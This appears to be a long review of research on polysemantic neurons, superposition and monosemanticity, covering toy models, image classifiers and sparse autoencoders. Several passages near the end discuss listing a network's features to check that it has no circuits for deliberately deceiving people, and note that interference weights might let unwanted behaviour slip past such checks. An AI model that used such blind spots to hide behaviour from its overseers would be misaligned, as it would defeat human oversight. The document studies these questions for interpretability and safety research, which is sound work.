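In toy networks with enough neurons and rare enough features, training can produce single-feature neurons. Gradient descent can reach a solution close to what a designer would write, with no increase in the loss. The evidence is weaker for convolutional networks. Most methods change only one or a few late layers, and many aim for neurons that respond to a single class rather than a single feature.

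### Penalising activity

Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy models by adding a penalty on the hidden activations, λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …), but the networks then did worse at their task.

Suppose a feature of importance I is active with a small probability p, at strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Storing it on one neuron with a weight of 1 adds λp/2 to the average penalty, while dropping it adds about Ip/3 to the average error. The network therefore does better by dropping any feature whose importance is below 1.5λ. With λ = 0.2, it drops every feature with importance below 0.3, including rare ones that could have shared a neuron with almost no added error.

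Even with the penalty, some neurons can end up with two features by chance, as they did in the model of Lecomte and colleagues.

### Different neurons with the same loss

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, looked for single-feature neurons that would not raise the loss. Their artificial data have 512 features, each present in one input out of 64, so a typical input contains eight. A fixed random matrix P compresses the 512 values, f, into 64 numbers, and the network receives only those. It has one hidden layer, usually with 1,024 ReLU neurons. There were three tasks:

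- **Decoding.** The network has to recover all 512 values from Pf.
- **Re-projection.** It has to predict Qf, which is a different random compression of the same features into 64 numbers.
- **Absolute values.** It receives the compressed difference between two sets of features and has to output the absolute value of each of the 512 differences.

The features overlap in the input, but the hidden layer has twice as many neurons as there are features. The experiment therefore tests whether training gives each feature its own neuron when there are enough neurons to do so.

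To score a neuron, Jermyn and colleagues turned on each feature alone at full strength, then divided the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all features. A neuron with activations of 3 and 1 for two features and 0 for the rest scores 0.75. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

On the decoding task, networks trained with different learning rates (the step size in gradient descent) reached the same loss but had very different neurons. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

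The monosemantic neurons had clearly negative biases, which filter out interference, while the polysemantic neurons had positive ones. Jermyn and colleagues used this difference to steer training by starting all the biases near −1. No neuron is active at that value, so every derivative is zero and the network cannot learn. They therefore made the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond, and stopped the shrinking for the second half of training.

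When started this way, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, and the loss was as low as before. For suitable starting biases, between 30 and 50 percent of the 1,024 neurons were monosemantic, or roughly 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neuron per feature. The best network trained with a penalty on activations had about as many, at a similar or slightly higher loss.

Re-projection gave similar results. On the absolute-value task, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, but starting with negative biases was not enough to produce them reliably. The biases also had to shrink more slowly, or the learning rate had to be high. Jermyn and colleagues think this is because the task takes longer to learn, so the biases can leave the useful range too early.

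### What extra neurons buy

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the width of the hidden layer. Widening it lowered the loss up to 512 neurons, one for each feature. Beyond that, the loss barely changed, and the extra neurons mainly increased the number of monosemantic ones. Starting with negative biases slightly raised the loss in networks with 256 to 512 neurons and lowered it in wider ones.

Researchers tentatively conclude that networks mix features within a neuron because they have too few neurons. This fits the superposition account, but it does not explain why networks with 1,024 neurons still mixed features when they started from ordinary biases. In those networks, the training procedure determined whether neurons mixed features.

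The extra neurons require more computation, since doubling the width doubles the number of weights. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this by leaving out connections at random. Even a modest number of missing connections raised the loss so much that a fully connected network did better for the same amount of computation.

The method also depends on features being sparse. As features became more common, the monosemantic neurons gradually disappeared, and almost none were left when a typical input had about 128 active features, twice the number of input dimensions.

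Even the most monosemantic networks kept some polysemantic neurons, about one for each input dimension (33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128). Together these neurons compute a nearly linear function that raises each output slightly, in proportion to how strongly the feature appears to be present. This corrects for the monosemantic neurons, which output zero for all weak signals, including real ones. A designer who assigned one neuron to each feature, as gradient descent did here, might not have thought to add this correction.

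### Tying filters to parts, classes and concepts

Researchers tried to influence what convolutional filters respond to well before the toy models. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) targeted late-layer filters that respond to, for example, both the head and the legs of a cat. It adds a loss term for each filter that rewards it for responding to one part of one category, at a single place in the image, without requiring part labels. According to *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, the loss itself assigns each filter to a category. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), a longer version of the 2017 paper, describes a mask that the network assigns to each filter for each image.

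The loss should separate heads from legs, but it also prevents some monosemantic neurons from forming. Each filter must represent a part that belongs to only one category, so it cannot become a general detector of wheels or fur.

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, used a learned gate to assign each filter to one or a few classes. The gate lets a filter's activation through only for images from its assigned classes. They report benefits for locating objects and detecting adversarial examples. But a filter assigned to cats can still respond to both heads and legs.

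Concept whitening avoids this by starting from a list of concepts. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) replaced a layer's batch normalisation with a step that removes correlations between the neurons and aligns the axes with the chosen concepts. They state that this does not reduce the network's accuracy. Concept whitening can undo the kind of mixing in the rotated code but not superposition, and it requires knowing the concepts in advance.

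Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured what class-specific neurons cost. For each neuron they computed

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average for the other classes. A neuron with averages of 0.9 and 0.3 has a selectivity of 0.5. They added −α times the average selectivity to the loss, so a positive α makes neurons more class-specific and a negative α makes them less so.

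In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, even the weakest push towards selectivity lowered accuracy. At α = 5, accuracy fell from 51.6 percent to about 25 percent. Discouraging selectivity, with α = −1, reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6 percent. Leavitt and Morcos also looked for the most selective combination of neurons, and its selectivity fell too, so the network had not just moved class information from individual neurons into combinations of them.

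These are strong results about class selectivity, with 20 training runs for each setting, but they provide little evidence about monosemanticity. A curve detector has low class selectivity because curves occur in every class, yet it can be monosemantic. Discouraging class-specific neurons might even produce more neurons like this. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) has the same limitation. It found that removing class-selective neurons from a trained ResNet-50 reduced accuracy less than removing random ones.

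### A sparse layer for galaxies

Several recent methods don't assign features to neurons in advance. Wu (2025), in *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, changed one step of an ordinary ResNet-18. Just before the output, the network computes 512 activations for each image. Wu kept the four largest and set the rest to zero, both during training and afterwards, so the output is a weighted sum of at most four numbers.

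The data came from 250,207 galaxies in the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. One task, which used 117,223 of them, was to predict a galaxy's metallicity (here, how much oxygen its gas contains) from its picture. Astronomers measure metallicity on a logarithmic scale in units called dex, and an error of 0.085 dex is about 22 percent.

| Method | Error (dex) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.085 |
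| Sparse network, four most frequently active neurons | 0.086 |
| Sparse network, two most frequently active neurons | 0.087 |

The sparse layer therefore reduced accuracy only slightly. Of the two neurons in the last row, one responds to red galaxies with bright centres and the other to blue disks seen edge-on. The second led Wu to a known flaw in the data. The survey's instruments collect more light from a disk's metal-poor outskirts when the disk is seen edge-on, which makes such galaxies look poorer in metals than they are.

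Wu inspected the images that activated each neuron most but did not score monosemanticity. The neuron for red galaxies was active in 99.6 percent of images, and the images that activated it most included both elliptical galaxies and face-on spirals. It may represent a single feature related to metallicity or a useful mixture of features. Predicting one number is much easier than sorting images into 1,000 categories, so the result does not show that four active neurons would be enough for an ordinary classifier. Earlier layers had no such limit, and their neurons may be as mixed as in any other network.

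### Training each layer separately

The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, gives each layer its own objective instead of training the whole network on a single loss at the output. Each layer is trained to be highly active for "positive" inputs and barely active for "negative" ones.

In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues divided the neurons of each layer into groups, one for each broad category such as dogs. During training, each group processes only inputs assigned to its category. A positive input is the sum of the representations of two images from the same category, and a negative input combines two categories. Tang and colleagues expected the neurons in each group to pick out finer distinctions, such as breeds.

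They trained three layers of this kind on top of CLIP, using photographs from ImageNet and STL-10, a ten-class collection. To score a neuron, they took the 20 images that activated it most. GPT-5.4-mini, a language model, captioned the images and wrote one sentence explaining what the images had in common. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash then judged whether the explanation fitted each caption. Across 430 neurons, the explanations fitted about 83 percent of the captions according to GPT-5.4-mini and 82 percent according to Gemini-3-Flash.

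This evidence is weaker than it appears. Tang and colleagues scored only neurons whose top images were already very similar, and they did not report scores for CLIP's own neurons under the same procedure. The test also leaves out weaker activations, where a polysemantic neuron's other features often show up. One neuron responds to chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks. Tang and colleagues interpret these as things that fasten or link, but a stricter judge might call the neuron polysemantic.

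The scored neurons are also in layers added to CLIP, whose own neurons stay as they were. Tang and colleagues separately trained whole networks with their method, and compared the accuracy with that of ordinary training:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group-contrastive forward-forward |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 75.8% |
| STL-10 | 91.7% | 68.4% |
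| CIFAR-100 | 65.9% | 49.9% |

These are the best results so far for forward-forward methods, but on photographs the method is 12 to 23 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. Tang and colleagues did not report monosemanticity scores for the networks in this table, so the results don't show how much accuracy a network would lose if all its neurons were single-feature.

Organising neurons in space does not seem to separate features either. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, placed the neurons of a vision transformer on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbours. Related neurons moved slightly closer together. Average selectivity, measured from 0 (equally active for all classes) to 1 (active for one class), hardly changed, going from 0.234 to 0.236. Accuracy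 fell from 61.2 to 59.6 percent. Like the index of Leavitt and Morcos, this score would miss a neuron that specialised in a texture or part found in many classes.

### The case against sparse architectures

Wu allowed four neurons to be active at once. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. Such a layer never adds two feature directions together, so they cannot overlap in the usual way. The researchers reported that individual neurons were still polysemantic, and concluded that designing models to be monosemantic was "more fundamentally non-viable" than they had thought. Two of them, Jermyn and Schiefer, had also worked on the toy models with negative biases.

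They explain the result with a single neuron that is either on or off. The input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each determines a different next word. The training loss is cross-entropy, −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives the correct word.

If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's word with certainty when the neuron is on and gives each of the other three words a probability of ⅓ when it is off. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network gives A's and B's words a probability of ½ each when the neuron is on, and gives the other two words ½ each when it is off.

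| The neuron is on for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A | ¾ · ln 3 = 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A or B | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.5 |

Cross-entropy is lower for the mixed neuron, because narrowing every input down to two words reduces the loss more than identifying one feature perfectly. The squared error, summed over the four words, is the same for both. This helps explain why Jermyn and colleagues, who used squared error, could find monosemantic solutions without increasing the loss. If errors on A's word counted double, the squared error would be 0.5 for the monosemantic neuron and 0.625 for the mixed one.

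The example shows that forcing neurons to be sparse does not stop a network from mixing features when a layer has too few neurons, but it leaves open what would happen in a layer wide enough for all the features. With one neuron for each of the four features, the network could predict every word perfectly and would have no reason to mix them. Bricken and colleagues drew their conclusion for language models, which may have far too many features to give each its own neuron. Image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy too, so the same reasoning should apply to them when they have too few neurons.

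After these experiments, Bricken and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders, which separate features after the network has been trained. *DUNE* also works on trained networks, splitting a neuron into parts that add up to the original.

### Do single-feature neurons help or harm performance?

In their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) treat this question as unsettled. Much of the evidence comes from language models, and researchers on opposing sides measured different things.

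Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, argue that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. When the team switched off neurons that respond to French text in language models of three sizes, the loss on French rose less in the larger models. But a larger model may have more monosemantic French neurons, so that losing one matters less.

They also developed a training method that discourages monosemantic neurons. It identifies them by how far an activation z is from the neuron's average:

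φ = (z − average)² / variance

The method raised the ImageNet accuracy of Swin, an image transformer, by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, depending on model size. It also slightly improved a language model and a network that forecasts rain from radar images. However, φ does not measure what a neuron responds to, so a neuron that is usually inactive but strongly active for cats and cars would get a high score for both. The method may therefore work by discouraging extreme activations of any kind.

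Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, replied that monosemanticity does not consistently fall as models get larger. By an indirect measure based on weights and biases, the two larger GPT-2 models they compared were more monosemantic than the medium one, but the still larger GPT-Neo was less monosemantic. They then added a penalty on correlated activations while training Llama language models to prefer better answers over worse ones. On a test of avoiding toxic text, the share of acceptable answers rose from 44 to 56 percent for one Llama 2 model, but only from 56 to 57 percent for a Llama 3 model.

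These gains don't show that monosemanticity helps, because Yan and colleagues measure it by the similarity between activation vectors for different inputs. By that measure, the aligned and rotated codes for curves and fur would get the same score.

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the best evidence of a benefit in convolutional networks. They trained ResNet-18 networks without labels to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. One version had a ReLU on its outputs, which made them non-negative. Two non-negative outputs have a dot product of zero only if no neuron is active in both, so this network has to use different neurons for images whose outputs training pushes apart. Most of its output neurons are active for a single class.

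Zhang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each network's outputs, with some of the labels deliberately wrong. These are the accuracies on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes:

| Wrong labels | Ordinary outputs | Non-negative outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 48.1% |

A sparse autoencoder applied to the ordinary outputs gave a similar pattern, with 66.2 percent accuracy on clean labels and 45.9 percent when 90 percent of the labels were wrong. The clearer outputs were also more accurate on images with added noise.

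The benefit is large, but it may come from sparsity or class selectivity. If 90 percent of labels are wrong, the true class is still the most common label among images of that class, at 10 percent against about 0.9 percent for each other class. A classifier can easily identify the true class if one neuron is active for that class and few others. This would not help a curve detector in an early layer.

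These results do not directly contradict those of Leavitt and Morcos, who used correct labels and applied their penalty to hidden layers. In both studies, class-specific neurons were at best neutral when the labels were correct. A direct test would vary how many unrelated features each hidden neuron responds to while keeping class selectivity fixed, which neither study did.

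## What do mixed neurons mean for interpreting a network?

When every neuron stands for one feature, a researcher can name the neurons and read each weight as a plain statement, such as "wheels excite the car detector". Mixed neurons prevent this. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 5 × 5 = 25 connections between features, which nobody can consider separately. They thought that researchers could still describe each case that excites a mixed neuron and reason about its circuits to some extent, but they called such neurons a major challenge for their whole approach.

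### A weight that cannot be read

Suppose neuron P outputs 1 for a cat and 1 for a car, while neuron R outputs 1 for a car only. In the next layer, a pet detector computes ReLU(P − R).

| Present | P | R | Pet detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A car has no effect on the pet detector because it activates both P and R, whose weights of +1 and −1 cancel (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0). A researcher who looked at only one of these weights could miss this. If P's top images were mostly car photographs, the researcher would conclude from P's weight that cars excite the detector. From R's weight, the researcher could conclude that cars suppress it. To get the right answer, the researcher has to know that a car activates both neurons and add up their contributions.

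If the weight from R were 0 instead and the weight from P stayed at +1, the detector would respond to cars as strongly as to cats. P's weight alone is therefore not enough to tell whether cars affect the pet detector.

Experiments that switch off a neuron have the same problem. Suppose the network also has a car detector, ReLU(P + R − 1), which outputs 1 for a car and 0 for a cat. Setting P to zero disables both detectors, so a researcher who meant to test the cat feature has removed the car feature too. Setting R to zero makes a car produce the same activations as a cat, so the pet detector responds to every car and the car detector responds to none. This result is misleading even though R has only one meaning, because the car feature also depends on the mixed neuron P.

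### Labels that miss most of a neuron's activity

Researchers usually label a neuron from the images that activate it most. This method would hide the weaker features in the toy neurons of Elhage and colleagues. How much a label can leave out depends on how common those weaker features are.

In a hypothetical collection of 50,000 photographs, a neuron has an activation of 10 on 50 photographs of violins, 3 on another 2,500 that show wood grain, and 0 on the rest. Wood grain accounts for 98 percent of the images that activate the neuron and 94 percent of its total activation, but someone who looked only at the 50 strongest images would see only violins and might label the neuron a "violin detector."

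The label might still be good enough if every neuron in the next layer has a bias that cancels activations of 3, because the wood grain then has no effect. But if one of those neurons has a large weight and no such bias, wood grain could affect the network's answers far more often than violins do. The top images don't show which case applies, so anyone who wants to rely on a label has to check weak activations and the weights that follow.

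### The case for listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues wanted to go beyond reading one circuit at a time and find a way to be confident that a network will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Tests cannot provide this confidence because they cover only the inputs somebody tried. A complete list of the network's features might help, because researchers could then check that certain circuits do not exist. It could also reveal problems nobody had thought to look for.

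Elhage and colleagues argue that listing a layer's features would be easy if the layer had a privileged basis and no superposition, because each feature would correspond to a neuron.

They qualified the argument in a footnote. A complete list of features would make it easy to show that a network has no "deceptive behavior" feature, but they did not expect that to be the useful claim, because a network that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too. They hoped instead to show that such features play no part in particular circuits. Similarly, an image classifier that diagnoses skin cancer may well recognise the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles, and its users would want to know that the ruler feature doesn't influence the diagnosis.

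Elhage and colleagues also called the list a significant step towards such claims, which is weaker than calling it proof. They thought every route to a list began to look very difficult for serious networks.

In the cat-and-car circuit, mixing would make the check unreliable. Someone verifying that cars do not influence the pet detector might look for weights from R, the known car neuron. In the original circuit, they would find a weight of −1 and wrongly conclude that cars influence the detector. In the version where R's weight is 0, they would conclude that cars have no influence, although cars affect the detector through P.

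Without superposition, a researcher can still find features that don't line up with neurons by finding one meaningful direction, removing it from the activations and searching what remains. Superposition breaks this procedure. If three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, removing the first leaves a line on which the other two point in opposite directions. Removing the second then removes the third as well, so the search finds only two of the three features.

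Conversely, if researchers had all the feature directions, they could use compressed sensing to convert the activations, with high probability, into those of a larger network without superposition. Elhage and colleagues therefore count any method that finds all the directions as a solution to superposition, whether it changes how networks are trained or analyses them afterwards.

### Splitting a channel in two

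Repairing single neurons is a more modest goal. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) did this in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*).

They first looked for channels that matter to more than one class. For each image, they multiplied a channel's activation by the derivative of the class score with respect to that activation to estimate the channel's contribution to the score. They counted a channel as relevant to a class if it contributed more than 3 percent of the total in at least three-quarters of the training images for that class. This is a demanding standard because the layer has 2,048 channels, so an equal share would be about 0.05 percent.

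A channel that is relevant to two breeds of dog may simply detect dogs. To exclude such cases, Hesse and colleagues repeated the calculation one layer back, listing how much each earlier channel contributes to the channel in question. They averaged these lists over the images of each class and called the channel polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two averages was below 0.5. Channel 1660, which is relevant to digital clocks and cauliflowers, was just below the threshold at 0.47. They chose the threshold by hand, after finding that almost all class pairs below it were far apart in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

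To split a channel, they divided its inputs into three parts: K, from earlier channels that matter mainly for clocks; C, from those that matter mainly for cauliflowers; and S, from all the rest. They then inserted a layer with three new channels in place of the old one:

- a clock channel that receives K + S
- a cauliflower channel that receives C + S
- a residual channel that receives only S

Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives (K + S) + (C + S) − S = K + C + S, which is the original total, so the network's answers stay the same.

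Hesse and colleagues applied the method to every channel in the layer that met their definition. The table gives the average activation of the new channels as a percentage of the original channel's activation.

| Images of | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 105 and 104 percent instead of the 100 an exact split would give, so the figures are approximate. Each new channel responds to its own class and barely to the other. Researchers can also optimise an image for each new channel separately. For channel 1660, these images were clearer than the original mixture of clock parts and cauliflower, though the clock image still had faint cauliflower patterns.

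The method relies on class labels, handles two classes at a time, and probably works best in late layers. Its test could also misclassify neurons with a single meaning as polysemantic. InceptionV1's dog-head neurons, for example, combine input from separate earlier neurons that detect left-facing and right-facing heads. A neuron that combined cases from different classes in this way could fall below the threshold even though it detects one thing.

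More importantly, the split separates only the channel's inputs. The old channel still comes after the three new ones and passes on their sum. It contributes to the scores for both classes, so a digital clock still raises the score for cauliflower, and the rest of the network has to outweigh the error.

### Sorting images by the neurons that contribute

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, used the same clue a year earlier without changing the network. They assumed that each meaning of a mixed neuron has its own circuit in the layers below. For a neuron k, they took the 100 images that activate it most and estimated the contribution of every neuron i in the previous layer:

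contribution of i = aᵢ · ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ

where a stands for activation. One of their neurons responds to hairy dogs and to mazes. On a dog photograph, most of its activation should come from earlier neurons for things like fur, and on a maze from neurons for things like parallel lines. A clustering algorithm sorts the 100 lists of contributions into groups, and each group becomes a "virtual neuron". To find out which meaning is active in a new image, one computes its list of contributions and picks the group with the nearest average.

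In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, Dreyer and colleagues found neurons that respond to both printed letters and orcas, or to both badgers and the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. To estimate how common such neurons are, they used CLIP to measure how similar a neuron's top images are to one another before and after sorting them into two groups. Sorting made a large difference for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons, or roughly 10 to 20 percent. This is less than the 31 percent that Mu and Andreas judged to be mixed in a ResNet-18, though the two counts used different networks and different ways of judging.

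O'Mahony and colleagues had grouped images by the activations of the whole layer instead. Sorting by contributions gave cleaner groups in ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, whether the images were split into two, three, four or five groups. This is probably because a layer's activations reflect everything in the image. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but some of its top images also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the layer's activations but are irrelevant to this neuron.

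Sorting a neuron's top images into two groups failed for some neurons. It could not separate the meanings of a neuron that had three. When many of the top images came from a single class, such as lacewings, those images were so alike that they formed one group and all the other images ended up in the second.

Another neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate groups, although the neuron responds to both in the same way. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether a method should separate images that look different or images that the network processes differently. The second seems the better goal for understanding the network's computation, but CLIP is a poor measure of whether a method achieves it.

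### Knowing the features is not enough

If researchers had the correct list of feature directions, they could combine the neuron weights into weights between features, as in the sum that showed that cars have no effect on the pet detector. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains why many of these weights would still not be readable.

Olah, Turner and Conerly use the term *interference weights* for weights that exist only because feature directions overlap. Their simplest example is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, in which the effective weights between features are the entries of WᵀW, the dot products of the feature directions. The network's only task is to copy each feature to its own output, so ideally each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to all others. With three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each feature has a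 weight of 1 to itself and −½ to each of the other two. Three of the nine weights copy the features, and the other six are interference weights.

In larger networks, a smaller share of the weights serves the task. One toy model has 100 features in 20 dimensions, and only 100 of the 10,000 weights between features serve the task. The rest affect the outputs too, but they increase the loss or leave it unchanged.

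In simple cases, interference weights are easy to recognise. Olah, Turner and Conerly trained two toy models from different seeds and compared them weight by weight. The useful weights were positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The useful weights were also larger, so ignoring small weights would remove most of the interference.

That shortcut fails in a harder model built to resemble what researchers had seen in a small language model. The harder model compresses 128 features into 16 dimensions and computes new features from them instead of copying them. Some of its interference weights are as large as some useful ones, so no size cut-off separates the two.

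Olah, Turner and Conerly discuss two more principled definitions:

- **Distance from the ideal.** An interference weight is the difference between the observed weight and the weight that the network would have without superposition.
- **Effect on the loss.** A weight is useful if removing it makes the loss noticeably worse, and interference otherwise.

Both take a lot of computation because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. With ten million features in each of two layers, there are 100 trillion possible connections between them. The note therefore tests signs of a useful weight that are easier to compute, such as its size, its average effect and how often it has an effect. They miss many useful weights but are much better at finding the ones that matter most to the loss.

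Whether interference weights can be safely ignored is an open question. Olah, Turner and Conerly think they quite likely can be when checking a network's alignment, but they are not fully convinced and ask readers to treat their whole note as preliminary. One reason for doubt is that interference weights may be a cause of adversarial examples. If so, someone who checked only the useful weights could correctly conclude that a circuit is absent, yet an attacker could still produce the unwanted behaviour through the interference weights. This possibility weakens the enumeration argument even for a network whose features are all known.

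### What sparse autoencoders recover

Sparse autoencoders are the most common way to try to obtain the list of features. Gorton's results on InceptionV1 were encouraging but consisted of a collection of examples. Since then, researchers have mostly tested the method on language models, and many of the results have been disappointing.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first used artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector from about 20 active features. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 directions to learn and typically 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8.

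When all features were equally common, one design, called TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as researchers expect in real networks, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent. All four accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, and they recovered almost entirely the most common features. Because of this bias, failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

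Nobody knows the right answer for a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. One was an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and the other was a restricted version in which each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

| Evaluation | Ordinary | Kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
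| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions in predicting when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Success in changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Another version, with completely fixed random directions, scored slightly higher at detecting concepts (0.69) but explained only 57 percent of the variance. With tens of thousands of directions, some will match a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these evaluations don't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

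That conclusion is sound, but the restricted autoencoders could still have learned a good deal about the features while staying "near random". A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that has turned by 37 degrees can reach 0.6 with a true feature. Limiting the turn to 18 degrees lowered the last score in the table only to 0.68, but even then a direction could reach a similarity of 0.31. The ordinary autoencoders were also better by more than chance in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, and in about two-thirds of those for concept detection and editing.

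Korznikov and colleagues also looked briefly at images, using autoencoders trained on four layers of CLIP. Some features in two of the layers were clearer than those of a random autoencoder, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. The features they found were about as interpretable as those from trained models. Since a random network has no learned features, the structure presumably comes from the text, which the network still passes on in scrambled form. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, several interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automatic method of describing features.

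Barez and colleagues review other faults that affect the list directly, including directions that are never active, duplicates, and results that change with the random seed. They also discuss *absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "dog" and "terrier" have directions at right angles, and a picture of a terrier activates both at strength 1. Describing the picture with both directions takes a total activation of 2, but a single direction halfway between them takes only 1.41. If the autoencoder uses that single direction for terriers, its "dog" direction is inactive for them, and a researcher who used the "dog" direction to check where the network represents dogs would miss every terrier.

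The evaluations also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the standard tests, concluded that two of them should not be used, and found more random variation in the others than the field had assumed. That variation could hide real differences between ordinary and restricted autoencoders, as well as progress from one design to the next.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders have mostly narrowed their claims. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that simpler methods may do better at tasks such as detecting or editing a concept the user already knows. It argues that the negative results concern such tasks, and that sparse autoencoders remain powerful for finding concepts nobody had thought of, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's outputs. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of the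 evaluations, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

The reply is reasonable for discovery, because a researcher who finds a surprising feature can test it separately, even if the autoencoder missed a hundred others. But the reply does not save the enumeration argument, which requires a complete list of features.

### Whether to study the neurons after all

Two of the largest interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues had argued for listing every feature. The team is moving towards work that could help with safety within 18 months, such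 as monitoring a model's activations for signs of misbehaviour and tracing the causes of incidents.

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, draws the opposite conclusion in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's mixed neurons. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made those layers look more disordered than they were. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 percent are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. On this view, researchers should study neurons directly instead of training a second network to replace them.

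Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and it is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people found the neurons of newer classifiers no easier to interpret than InceptionV1's. The experiment's result might differ because it sampled neurons from many layers and did not hold model size and training data fixed. The disagreement may also depend on the meaning of "easily interpretable". If a neuron qualifies when a person can name what the images that activate it most strongly have in common, it could still respond weakly to many other things. But if the neurons' weak activations and weights are also easy to interpret, image classifiers may need much less repair than researchers have assumed over a decade of work on mixed neurons.
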